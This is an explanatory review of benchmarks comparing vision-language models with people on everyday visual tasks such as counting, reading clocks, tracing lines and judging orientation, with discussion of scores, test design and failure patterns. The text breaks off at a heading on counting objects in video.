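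Knowledge cannot explain every case in which a model outperforms people. *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) used computer-rendered images of everyday objects from only eight categories, placed in one of four corners of a plain background. Some tasks tested a single ability, such as reporting where an object was. Composite tasks combined several abilities over a sequence of images. A typical one might ask whether the objects in two images belonged to the same category, then ask a different follow-up question depending on the answer.

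GPT-4o scored higher than people on three of these composite tasks and lower on two others:

| Composite task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Object category, low complexity | 82.5% | 91.3% |
| Object category, high complexity | 72.5% | 83.7% |
| Object location, low complexity | 92.5% | 66.0% |
| Object location, medium complexity | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| Object location, high complexity | 75.0% | 64.7% |

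The evidence that GPT-4o trailed people on simple spatial tasks is stronger than the evidence that it beat them on complicated ones. Each human score in the table comes from 40 answers, five from each of eight people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 to 14 percentage points on the three tasks where GPT-4o led. Its leads were 9 to 13 points, so chance could explain any one of them. But it trailed by more than 26 points on the easiest location task, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. People also scored 98.8% at picking out an object by its position and ignoring the others, while GPT-4o scored 75.9%.

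The location tasks also show that what is difficult for people has little in common with what is difficult for models. When complexity rose from low to medium, people's scores fell by 22.5 points, while GPT-4o's rose by about 17. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may reason in a way that suits if-then-else instructions, which the low-complexity tasks left out, but they did not check this. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better on both kinds of task.

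### Everyday visual inference

Models appear less strong at inference when the inference is one that people make at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, contains 522 tasks about ordinary photographs and videos. In one, the model has to judge whether a car could fit between two parked cars. In another, it has to work out why someone stopped running after a bus. The tasks cover four domains: time and causes, physical space, social understanding, and patterns or rules that a scene implies.

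The authors rejected tasks that needed specialised knowledge and tasks that a close-up of the right part of the picture would settle immediately. Three reviewers in turn then had to agree on the answer. Only 522 of the 3,466 proposed tasks passed. This filter favours people, since it removed questions on which people disagreed, but the authors describe no step that selected questions because models failed them.

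Models and people answered in their own words, and an answer had to meet every criterion to count as correct. Twenty people scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 53.6% over three attempts per task. GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 46.6%, and most models scored below 40%. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the current gap between models and people may be somewhat smaller.

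People said they were unsure on 63 of the tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the image or video, so it could answer few of the questions from general knowledge alone. That figure probably understates how much it could have guessed, because the instructions told it not to guess if it lacked information, which an ordinary blind control does not do. Most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, and it answered only four tasks correctly on all three attempts.

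Some of the marking is debatable. One question asks what caused a pile of debris that includes broken gravestones. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was "likely" an earthquake, but the reference answer is that the picture does not show the cause. A reasonable person might accept the model's hedged answer. But people answered under the same rules, and it would take about 200 questions like this to account for a gap of nearly 40 points.

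On still images, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%. Models received these images at or close to full resolution, so a difference in viewing conditions does not explain the gap either. Such a difference could have affected the video results, because many models received videos as a limited number of reduced frames.

### The social questions

Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24.4% on it, compared with 34.1% on the other three domains. In one task, a woman with curly hair is buying ice cream at a stand, and the model must say who will be served next. GPT-6 Astra chose the woman, apparently because it had not recognised that she was already being served.

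GPT-6 Astra, the best model, trailed people by 43 points on the social tasks, slightly more than the 41 points it trailed by in physical space, where the questions are about things like reach and lines of sight. About three-quarters of the social tasks use video, which was harder for nearly all the models. People also found the social questions slightly harder than most, scoring 89.1%. These results are not enough to conclude that models have a special problem with other people's minds.

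### Errors of seeing and errors of inference

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 of the models' wrong answers by their main cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning that the model misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. Another 41% involved facts the picture only implied, such as a person's intention or an earlier event. Only 5% were reasoning errors, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

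This appears to support the claim that models infer well but see badly, though the boundary between the categories is blurred. The largest single cause, at 21% of all failures, was missing the decisive cue in the scene. The paper classifies this as an error about implied facts, but overlooking a visible cue is arguably an error of perception. Reclassifying it would raise the share of perception errors from 53% to about 75% and reduce the share of errors about implied facts to about 20%.

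It can be hard to tell where a model's ability ends. In one example, a picture shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels, which would be a sensible answer about most robots. The written answer doesn't show whether the model failed to notice that this robot was upside down, or noticed but failed to connect that with the question.

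The labels are also unreliable because Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. It had to infer the cause of each mistake from text, much as a reader of this example does. The exact percentages may therefore be inaccurate, but the share of pure reasoning errors would still be small even if a good many labels were wrong.

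Models are often good at drawing conclusions from facts they have been given or have read correctly from an image, but they are much worse at working out which facts in an ordinary scene matter.

### More reasoning and tools

Letting models reason for longer helped some more than others. Guo and colleagues report scores at different levels of effort for each of the benchmark's 11 subdomains. Averaging these scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each subdomain, gives GPT-6 Astra about 40% at medium effort and about 50% at maximum, with one attempt per task. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 gains only about two points between its lowest and highest settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gains almost nothing.

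The authors conclude that explicit deliberation is not the main driver of performance. They cite a 14-point drop in GPT-6 Astra's score on working out past events when its reasoning effort rose from high to extra high. But that subdomain has only 50 tasks, so the drop is only seven answers and could easily be chance. The other two models' small gains are better evidence for the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's ten-point gain suggests that reasoning helps, though most of the gap remains.

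Tools made a bigger difference for some models. On 388 of the tasks, the researchers ran four models inside coding agents, which let them crop and enlarge images and inspect a scene in many steps. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%, but both used more than ten times as much reasoning as before. Two OpenAI models gained five to eight points with a much smaller increase in reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with tools, at 59.3%, still more than 30 points below people.

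When the four models used tools to look at the images again, their missed cues fell from 154 to 110 in total, and their misidentified objects, people or roles fell from 181 to 147. But they treated things that overlap in the picture as if they were aligned in space about as often as before, with 102 such errors without tools and 101 with them. In one of the benchmark's examples, GPT-6 Astra claimed that the "T" in a shop sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down, apparently because one appeared above the other in the photograph.

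Guo and colleagues explain that enlarging a flat image cannot restore the depth the camera lost. That can only be part of the explanation, because people scored 94.9% on the physical and spatial tasks using the same flat images. The images must therefore contain enough depth cues, such as relative size and which objects block others, for a person to work out the layout.

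## Which simple tasks on still images do models fail?

Models fail most clearly at counting. In a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy, GPT-6 Astra solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three tries at each. Leading models also often misjudge which way something faces, and they misread text that differs from what would normally be expected. Models have improved much faster at following lines and telling similar shapes apart, which were serious weaknesses at the start of the year.

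Three benchmarks drew attention to such failures in 2024. MMVP uses pairs of pictures that the CLIP encoder represents almost identically, even though they differ in important details (*Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). BLINK collects tasks that a person can do almost instantly. People scored 95.7% on it, far ahead of the leading models of the time (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *BabyVision*, 2026). BlindTest, introduced in *Vision language models are blind*, includes questions such as how many times two lines cross. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that later models have largely solved MMVP, but does not list BLINK or BlindTest among the solved tests.

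### Clinical vision tests

In late 2024, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tests like those a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* describes the work. Of the 51 tests, drawn from six collections, 29 were clinical and 22 came from experimental psychology. The researchers compared each score with the scores of healthy adults, using published results for 24 tests and running an online experiment for the other 27. Most of the pictures could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers scanned them from booklets that are not available online or generated them with a program.

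On average, the models were slightly better than people at recognising objects. They could name a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette. They did much worse on low-level vision (judging basic features such as the length or angle of a line) and also did badly on mid-level vision (grouping those features into shapes and working out which shape is in front). For example, they struggled to say which of two unfamiliar blobs matched a third.

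The type of question might explain part of this difference, since most of the tests that asked for a name were object recognition tests. But it cannot explain why the models named letters and shapes as well as people did when these were drawn separately, and much less accurately when the same letters and shapes overlapped. The three models also had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 between their scores, so the weakness was not limited to one company's model.

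Following a clinical convention, the researchers treated a score as a sign of impairment if it was more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy adults fall below this threshold on any one test, so a healthy adult who took 50 tests would fall below it about once by chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fell below it on 18 of the 50 tests for which the researchers could calculate it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16.

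The threshold shows how unusual a score is, not how bad it is. Suppose healthy adults average 98% on a test with a standard deviation of one point. A score of 95% then counts as impaired. If they average 80% with a standard deviation of ten points, a score of 61% does not. The tests in one battery also had only five questions each, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points.

A score that would be very rare among healthy adults still shows a real difference between a model and people, whatever produced it, but the diagnosis that a person would receive does not apply to a model. In a person, a low score suggests damage to an ability that nearly everyone has, and it helps a clinician predict what else the person will find difficult. Storrs told the University of Auckland that a person with the models' results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty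 in interpreting shapes and patterns that brain damage can cause. People with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too. Case reports describe patients who recognise everyday objects but cannot disentangle two overlapping shapes, but such patients are extremely rare. A clinician relying on the diagnosis would therefore wrongly predict that the models were bad at naming objects.

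All three models are now out of date, so the study is mainly useful for showing that a system can learn to recognise objects very well without first learning to compare two lines.

### BabyVision

BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues released in January 2026, used newer models and simpler material. It has 388 questions, which the authors developed from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. The questions fall into four groups:

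- **Fine-grained discrimination:** noticing small differences, for example when matching an object to its shadow or finding the odd one out.
- **Visual tracking:** following something across the picture, such as a tangled line, a route through a maze or a line on a metro map.
- **Spatial perception:** working in three dimensions, for example by counting stacked blocks or imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look.
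- **Visual pattern recognition:** finding the rule behind a series of pictures, such as a rotation, and choosing the picture that fits.

Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 followed with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues chose pictures for their content and checked that two experts agreed on every answer. They don't mention dropping questions that models got right, so such filtering is less likely to explain the low scores here than in most tests of this kind.

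Gemini scored between 43% and 54% in each of the four groups, which makes the weakness look uniform. The individual tasks show that it was not:

| Task | Group | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines | Tracking | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Logic patterns | Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Views of a 3D object | Spatial | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Maze | Tracking | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
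| Counting 3D blocks | Spatial | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding the same picture | Discrimination | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connecting lines | Tracking | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks, but no model got more than about a fifth of those questions right. Chen and colleagues think that models do better when they can put a task into words. A rule such as "rotate by a quarter turn each time" is easier to state than the exact course of a winding line. This explanation fits the scores on logic patterns and mazes, but it doesn't explain why Gemini did so well on one of the line tasks and so badly on another.

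In one example of a tracking error, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper to the correct bin but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Its written reasoning described a plausible route for the cup, along the left side and then the bottom of the picture. According to the paper, Gemini had switched from one line to another where they crossed.

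The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from a single school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above that level but about 20 percentage points below the average six-year-old. That gap is only four questions, so it would be unwise to assign Gemini a mental age. The comparison with adults is much more reliable because the adults answered all 388 questions.

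By June 2026, Kimi K2.6 had reached 68.5%, the highest of the four results listed by LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores. That closed 42% of the gap between Gemini's January score and the adults' average in about five months. Kimi's and Gemini's scores may not be strictly comparable, because developers choose their own test conditions, such as whether a model can run code to examine the picture.

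### HumanSightBench

Kimi K2.6 was also tested on a newer and much larger test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It solved only 42.2% of the questions, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. The test has 2,876 short-answer questions about single images, divided into seven categories and 21 abilities. In one question, the model is shown three egg trays and must say how many eggs they can hold.

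A question had to pass five checks, which the authors call gates:

1. **Question clarity.** The wording has to settle matters such as whether partly hidden objects count, and what form the answer should take.
2. **Answer uniqueness.** There must be exactly one correct answer.
3. **Visual grounding.** The image alone must justify that answer, without outside knowledge or unsupported assumptions.
4. **Human solvability.** Three ordinary adults who have not seen the models' answers must each answer correctly. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in, but may not edit the picture.
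5. **Text-only shortcut filtering.** Nobody should be able to infer the answer from the wording or from common expectations without seeing the image.

After these checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models. They do not report which models they used, what counted as too easy, or how many questions they removed.

The fourth check is strict, but it does not guarantee that every adult would succeed. If 80% of adults answer a question correctly, there is about a 51% chance that three adults chosen at random will all do so. Su and colleagues therefore treat solvability as a condition for including a question and do not report an overall human score.

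GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, at 65.6%. Qwen-3.8-Max scored 63.9%, and GLM-4.6V had the lowest score, at 24.0%. These are pass@3 scores, so they can overstate how often a model is right when asked once. GPT-6 Astra's average single-try accuracy could be anywhere from 21.9%, if it got each question it solved right on only one of three tries, to 65.6%, if it got them right on all three.

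The table gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on eight of the abilities and one whole category:

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading text content | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Visual reasoning | 32 | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Relative orientation and viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 24.6% | 68.9% |
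| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Fine-grained discrimination (whole category) | 181 | 46.4% | 83.4% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Shape recognition | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |

The overall score depends little on counting, which makes up less than 5% of the benchmark, while reading text and interpreting charts and shapes make up 71%. GPT-6 Astra failed 95 of the 131 counting questions on all three tries. Solving all 95 would have raised its overall score only from 65.6% to about 69%.

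Su and colleagues warn that the scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because they removed the easy questions. This may also skew comparisons between abilities, since some may have lost a larger share of their questions than others. The filtering probably lowered the scores for reading text a lot, because models read most ordinary text well.

The researchers also caution that a model may see an image correctly and still be marked wrong. It may have misunderstood the question, reasoned badly or answered in the wrong form, or the language model that marked the answers may have made a mistake. The paper reports no human check of the marking. Image size also complicates the results. The researchers shrank the pictures for some models, including Qwen-3.8-Max, but gave GPT-6 Astra the originals, so their resizing does not explain GPT-6 Astra's poor counting. OpenAI's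 systems may still have shrunk the pictures afterwards.

### Counting

Counting requires a model to find every object, leave out everything else and count nothing twice. A model that makes very few mistakes per object can still miscount most crowded pictures. Suppose it handles each object correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, and its mistakes never cancel out. It would count 11 forks correctly about 90% of the time, but 106 objects only about 34% of the time. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested seven perceptual skills with computer-generated pictures of simple shapes and found that every model did worse as the problems grew larger.

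But slips of this kind cannot explain the worst errors. One HumanSightBench picture contains many coloured rings, one of them inside a red box, and the task is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as the boxed one. The correct answer is 106. In an earlier round of testing, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. A model that made a mistake on 1% of the rings would usually be off by no more than two or three.

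The other models were wrong in different ways:

| Model | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Average of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 28 | 39 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 121 | 85 |
| Seed-Evolving | 150 | 171 | 157 |

A user who saw GPT-6 Astra's three answers would at least know that something was wrong. Kimi K2.6's answers would be more misleading because they are close together and all far too low. Averaging doesn't help either, since no model's average is within 20 of the right answer.

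The example is less convincing as a question people find easy, because counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means counting nearly two a second while also comparing colours. Under the benchmark's rules, reviewers should flag questions that need extensive manual counting, so it is a little surprising that this one was kept. Still, a person in a hurry would be more likely to answer 103 than 16.

Counting accuracy depends on the type of task as well as the number of objects. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 66.7% when counting clusters and 61.4% when counting identical patterns, but only 20.5% when counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack. Some of the blocks are hidden, so the model has to infer them from the shape of the stack. Adults scored highest on the blocks, at 100%, compared with 92.7% on the patterns and 88.9% on the clusters.

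### Four patterns of failure

Su and colleagues use the ring question to illustrate a pattern they call pseudo-measurement. The models' written reasoning covered the picture region by region and included coordinates for the rings, as if the models had measured their positions. But the coordinates did not correspond to a reliable count. Users might trust the answer more because the reasoning looks careful.

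They call the second pattern prior substitution, which means answering with what one would expect to see. When asked for the text in a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto", all four models they examined answered "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on every try. The answer is incorrect, but it is a reasonable guess about what the artist meant, and a person skimming the page might well make it too.

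In the third, which they call a failure of gestalt integration, a model picks up local details but misses the whole. The picture is made of zigzag stripes that together form a panda. None of the twelve answers was a panda. The models answered cat, tiger and fox, which the authors attribute to cues such as ear shape and stripe colour.

The last pattern is orientation collapse, where a model reports the nearest standard direction instead of the actual one. In one image, a cartoon fox's head faces the viewer, but its eyes point to the left. When asked which way the fox is looking, the models answered "toward the observer" all twelve times. They seem to have relied on the head's position and ignored the eyes.

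With the fox and the speech bubble, four models from four companies gave the same wrong answer three times each, so asking again or asking a different model would not have helped. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, at least when the picture contains something that looks more ordinary than it is. With the rings, the answers differed between tries and between models, which was a warning that they might be wrong.

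Su and colleagues took these examples from questions that all the models had failed, and say the examples do not establish how common each pattern is or what causes it. The pattern names describe the wrong answers. In "orientation collapse", for instance, the model may have failed to detect where the eyes were pointing, or it may have detected this but still answered based on the direction of the head.

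### Weak points that recur

A weakness that appears in only one benchmark may come from how its questions were written. Two other tests from July 2026 help to check this. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course for questions that were easy for people but that leading models of October 2025 had failed. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, of which about 43 combine a picture with a question to answer in words. Over four tries at each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.7%. Both scored about 83% to 84% on the questions without pictures. Earlier models had failed both kinds, so the lower scores on picture questions suggest that newer models had fixed fewer of the visual failures. The gap between the two models on picture questions, though, amounts to fewer than four questions.

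To build *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the model's first mistake in each wrong answer on 42 existing benchmarks. They grouped the perceptual mistakes under ten basic abilities, then wrote 3,000 new questions, each meant to test only one ability. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60%.

Counting is the failure that recurs most clearly across tests. Every model in Blind-Spots-Bench scored 60% or less at counting objects in pictures. Counting was also the weakest of the 21 abilities in HumanSightBench, with an average of 16.0% across the eight models, and miscounted objects made up 23% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. These three tests deliberately favoured questions that models fail. BabyVision describes no such filter, yet its stacked-block task was still hard for every model.

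Position and direction caused even more of the errors in Humanity's First Exam than counting did. In HumanSightBench, questions about relative orientation and viewpoint had the fourth-lowest average score, at 39.2%. Spatial reasoning was also the most common type of task in Blind-Spots-Bench, although that includes questions without pictures and requests to draw something. The evidence is less specific than for counting because "spatial" covers very different tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra does much better at recognising a mirror image than at judging which way a fox is looking, though both involve direction.

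Line tracing and fine-grained discrimination were major weaknesses in BabyVision, but GPT-6 Astra scored over 80% on both in HumanSightBench. Some of that difference could come from the benchmarks using different questions. But when GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra answered the same HumanSightBench questions about the same full-size pictures, the share of line-tracing questions answered wrong on all three tries fell from 72% for Sol to 16% for Astra. For counting, it fell only from 89% to 73%. There were just 25 line-tracing questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a change of 14 questions out of 25 is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI's models seem to have improved more at tracing lines than at counting.

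On PerceptionBench, models did worst on average in a different category, perception-related hallucination, which roughly means reporting things that are not in the picture. HumanSightBench and BabyVision have no such category, so their results neither support nor contradict this. A benchmark can only identify the weakest of the abilities it tests.

Some weaknesses are specific to particular models. Lin and colleagues found that models with similar overall scores could have sharply different profiles, and Santelmo and colleagues found that no model was best at every type of task. On HumanSightBench's 484 character recognition questions, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.9%, a gap of about 63 questions, even though Qwen-3.8-Max was given reduced pictures. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on counting, with 27.5% to Qwen-3.8-Max's 22.9%.

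## How well do models read clocks, count and follow events in video?

Models have become much better at reading clocks but are still worse than people. On ClockBench, a test with unusual clock faces, the best score rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, compared with about 90% for people. The gap is wider for counting objects in video. On a benchmark from October 2026, the best model gave the exact number in 27.6% of short videos, while people did so in 90.8% of a sample of those videos.

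Reading clocks, counting and following events in video are procedural tasks, and a model can fail at them in two ways. It may make small errors that accumulate over many steps, in which case accuracy should fall steadily as the task gets longer. Or it may do most steps well but keep failing at the same one, in which case making that step easier should remove most of the errors.

### The steps in reading a clock

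Reading a clock requires finding its two hands, telling them apart, judging their angles, converting those angles into an hour and minutes, and then checking that the hour and minutes agree.

Suppose a clock shows 2:55. The hour hand moves half a degree a minute, so it is 87.5° clockwise from the 12, just short of the 3 at 90°. If a model misjudges the hour hand by only 3.5° and puts it at 91°, the hand appears to have passed the 3, and the model answers 3:55, which is an hour off. The same error in the minute hand would change the answer by just over half a minute.

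Checking that the hands agree can prevent this. At 3:55 the hour hand would be at 117.5°, almost at the 4, so comparing the hands rules out 3:55. If *h* and *m* are the angles of the hour and minute hands in degrees, the hour is (*h* − *m*/12)/30, rounded to the nearest whole number, with 0 meaning 12. Here that is (91 − 27.5)/30, or about 2.1, so the hour is 2. This method gives the right hour even if the reader misjudges the hour hand by nearly 15°. Stanford HAI warns that an error in one step can cascade into the next, but combining the two hands in the last step can also correct an earlier error.

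The check is less useful when a model swaps the hands. Three o'clock with the hands swapped becomes 12:15, and the only sign of the error is that the supposed hour hand points straight at the 12 instead of 7.5° past it. Some swaps are even reasonable. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reads scanned cognitive tests, including clocks drawn by patients. In one drawing, the hands were about equally long and pointed to the 12 and the 4. The official answer was 12:20, and the model answered 4:00. A real clock with its hands exactly on those numbers shows four o'clock, so the model's answer may fit the drawing at least as well.

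### ClockBench

Alek Safar released ClockBench in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, he made 180 clocks from scratch, in 36 designs, to avoid overlap with the models' training data. The designs mix Roman and Arabic numerals and different orientations. Each clock comes with four questions. In the first, the model has to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. In the others, it has to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

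At launch, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3%, or 24 of the 180. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, or 91 clocks, according to Stanford HAI. (Its summary gives 50.1%, probably a slip, since 50.1% of 180 is not a whole number.) Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that by mid-September GPT-5.6 Sol led a list of 36 models with 66.7%, or 120 clocks, and that the human score was 90.7%. The best models had closed about two-thirds of the gap with people in a year. GPT-6 Astra and other leading models of late 2026 may do better.

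When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, as one would expect if they slightly misjudged the minute hand. The models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Errors that large usually mean that the model chose the wrong hour or swapped the hands.

The olympiad gold and the clock-reading score that Stanford HAI contrasts come from different models. Gemini Deep Think achieved the olympiad result in 2025, while GPT-5.4 had the highest clock score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best Gemini model on the same clock chart, scored 32.2%.

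In an earlier study, *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) found a similar contrast within a single model. They tested seven models on 62 clocks and on questions about yearly calendars. OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly but read only three of the clocks. A model that knows the year can work out many calendar answers by arithmetic, without looking closely at the picture, but to read a clock it has to see where the hands are.

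Long reasoning did not reliably help with clocks either. On an earlier version of ClockBench's leaderboard, the ordinary version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Long reasoning does not always hurt, however, since GPT-5.4 achieved its 50.6% at high effort.

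ClockBench's odd designs probably make its clocks harder to read than ordinary wall clocks. Some researchers already trust models to read simpler ones. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, along with a third clock reader, to judge whether AI-generated pictures of clocks were readable. Any mistakes the models make in reading those clocks will affect the image generator's scores.

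Illingworth attributes the progress to how easy it is to generate any number of clock pictures labelled with the correct time. That is plausible, though he gives no evidence of what the developers did. If he is right, models may have learned to read many kinds of clock without learning a method that works on unfamiliar ones.

### Which step goes wrong

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on GPT-4.1. They generated normal clocks, clocks with distorted faces like those in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and clocks with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads, using 150 random times for each kind.

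| Type of clock | GPT-4.1's average error |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4 minutes |
| Distorted face | 23 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes |

The thin hands caused much larger errors than the distorted face, though a person would probably find the distorted face stranger. The errors were larger mainly because GPT-4.1 mixed up the hands on 45 of the clocks with thin hands, where its average error was 2 hours 48 minutes. On 99 others it identified the hands correctly, and its average error was 15 minutes. The researchers could not classify the remaining six. The 45 mix-ups therefore account for about 84% of the total error on the 144 classified clocks. Fu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 relied too much on thickness to tell the hands apart, probably because its training pictures were not varied enough.

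This is good evidence of one weak step, but there may be others. Even when GPT-4.1 identified the thin hands correctly, its average error was almost four times as large as on normal clocks. To find out why, the researchers showed it clocks with a single hand and asked which minute mark the hand pointed to. It was off by an average of 6.5° with a normal hand and 8.1° with a thin one. They considered the difference too small to explain the worse results on complete clocks, and concluded that confusion about one part of a picture can make a model worse at judging other parts.

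That conclusion is tentative. GPT-4.1's average error for a normal hour hand was 2.4° on a complete clock but 6.5° when the hand was alone, even though a single hand should be easier to read. The one-handed clocks may have been unfamiliar to the model, or the two measurements may not be comparable. IPTC (2026), the Madrid research centre involved in the study, presents the results as a sign that larger models and more data don't necessarily bring deeper understanding. The results show that GPT-4.1's skill depended heavily on how the hands looked, but not whether that is still true of models that score five times as high on ClockBench as the best model did when the benchmark launched.

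*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), a blog post written with the help of an AI model, separates the steps more directly. Its first main experiment replaced the clock with a half-circle of letters from A to S, spaced ten degrees apart, and a single line pointing towards one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 named the right letter in all 185 trials when the line reached the letters. When the line covered only three-quarters of the distance, Opus was right in 51% of trials, and some of its answers were near the opposite end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 94% with full-length lines to 47% with three-quarter lines and 27% with half-length ones.

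A person can imagine the line continuing until it meets the scale, but these models apparently could not do so reliably. This might explain why they misread hour hands, which usually stop well short of the numbers. Lengthening the hour hand removed that problem but made the two hands look alike, and both models read only 29 of 50 such clocks correctly. For example, Opus read three o'clock as 12:15 on all five tries.

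In the next test, the hour hand was red and wider, the minute hand was blue, and the models were told which was which. Swaps almost disappeared. Sonnet's score rose to 43 out of 50 and Opus's to 38. In most of the remaining errors, the hour hand was nearly at the next number and the model gave that number as the hour, reading 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40. Adding a reminder of the rule fixed most of these errors but caused new ones. Both models then read 1:15 as 12:15 every time.

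These experiments support the idea that models are weak at particular steps better than the idea that small slips accumulate. Making the hands easy to tell apart removed one type of error but not another, and the models repeated the same wrong answers across tries, whereas random slips would have produced more varied answers. The models seem to be weak at three steps at least: following a short pointer, telling the hands apart and choosing the hour. But the two-handed tests used only ten different clock readings, with five tries at each, on two models from one company, so the percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on clocks in general.

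The post predicts that speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges will cause the same trouble. The half-circle test makes this likely where a needle stops short of its scale, though the post includes no tests of real gauges. But reading a gauge with one needle doesn't require telling two hands apart, so a model that reads clocks badly might still read some gauges well.

### Keeping count along a path

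*OrdinalBench* (Tozaki and Miyamori, 2026) tests how models perform as a task gets longer, which clock reading cannot show because it takes a fixed number of steps. The task is ordinal counting, which means finding the object in a given position, such as the seventh. Each of the 39,000 questions shows objects arranged in a loop or along a maze-like path. The model has to start at one of them, follow a rule such as "go clockwise", and name the Nth object, where N can be as large as 300. It also has to write out every step, so the researchers could see where each count went wrong.

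On flat pictures of a simple loop, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, named the right object 32.8% of the time. GPT-5 scored 15.6%, only slightly better than the 11.7% expected from guessing. GPT-5 did best on the mazes, with 11.0%, compared with about 2.5% from guessing. Tozaki and Miyamori report no human score, and none of the models is newer than 2025.

GPT-5's written steps on the simple loops show that it rarely recovered from a mistake. On average, its counts were correct for 17.1% of their length before the first mistake, and including correct steps after that point raises the figure only to 18.7%. This means only about 2% of the steps from the first mistake on were correct. Recovery is hard because skipping one object puts every later position off by one and, unlike with the clock, there is no second hand to check against.

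In some questions, the model had to count only every second object, every third, and so on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.6% when it counted every object on a simple loop, but only 11.8%, about the level of guessing, when it counted every second one. For many models, the correct part of the count shrank to 5% or 6% of its length when they had to skip objects. Their counts usually went wrong near the start, before many slips could have accumulated, so they had probably failed to apply the skipping rule at all.

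A good reasoner could also avoid much of the counting. On a loop of 20 objects, the 300th is the same as the 20th because 300 is a multiple of 20. Most people who noticed this would divide instead of counting. The instruction to list each step left a model little choice but to write out all 300, and it would have to get every one right.

### Counting objects in a video

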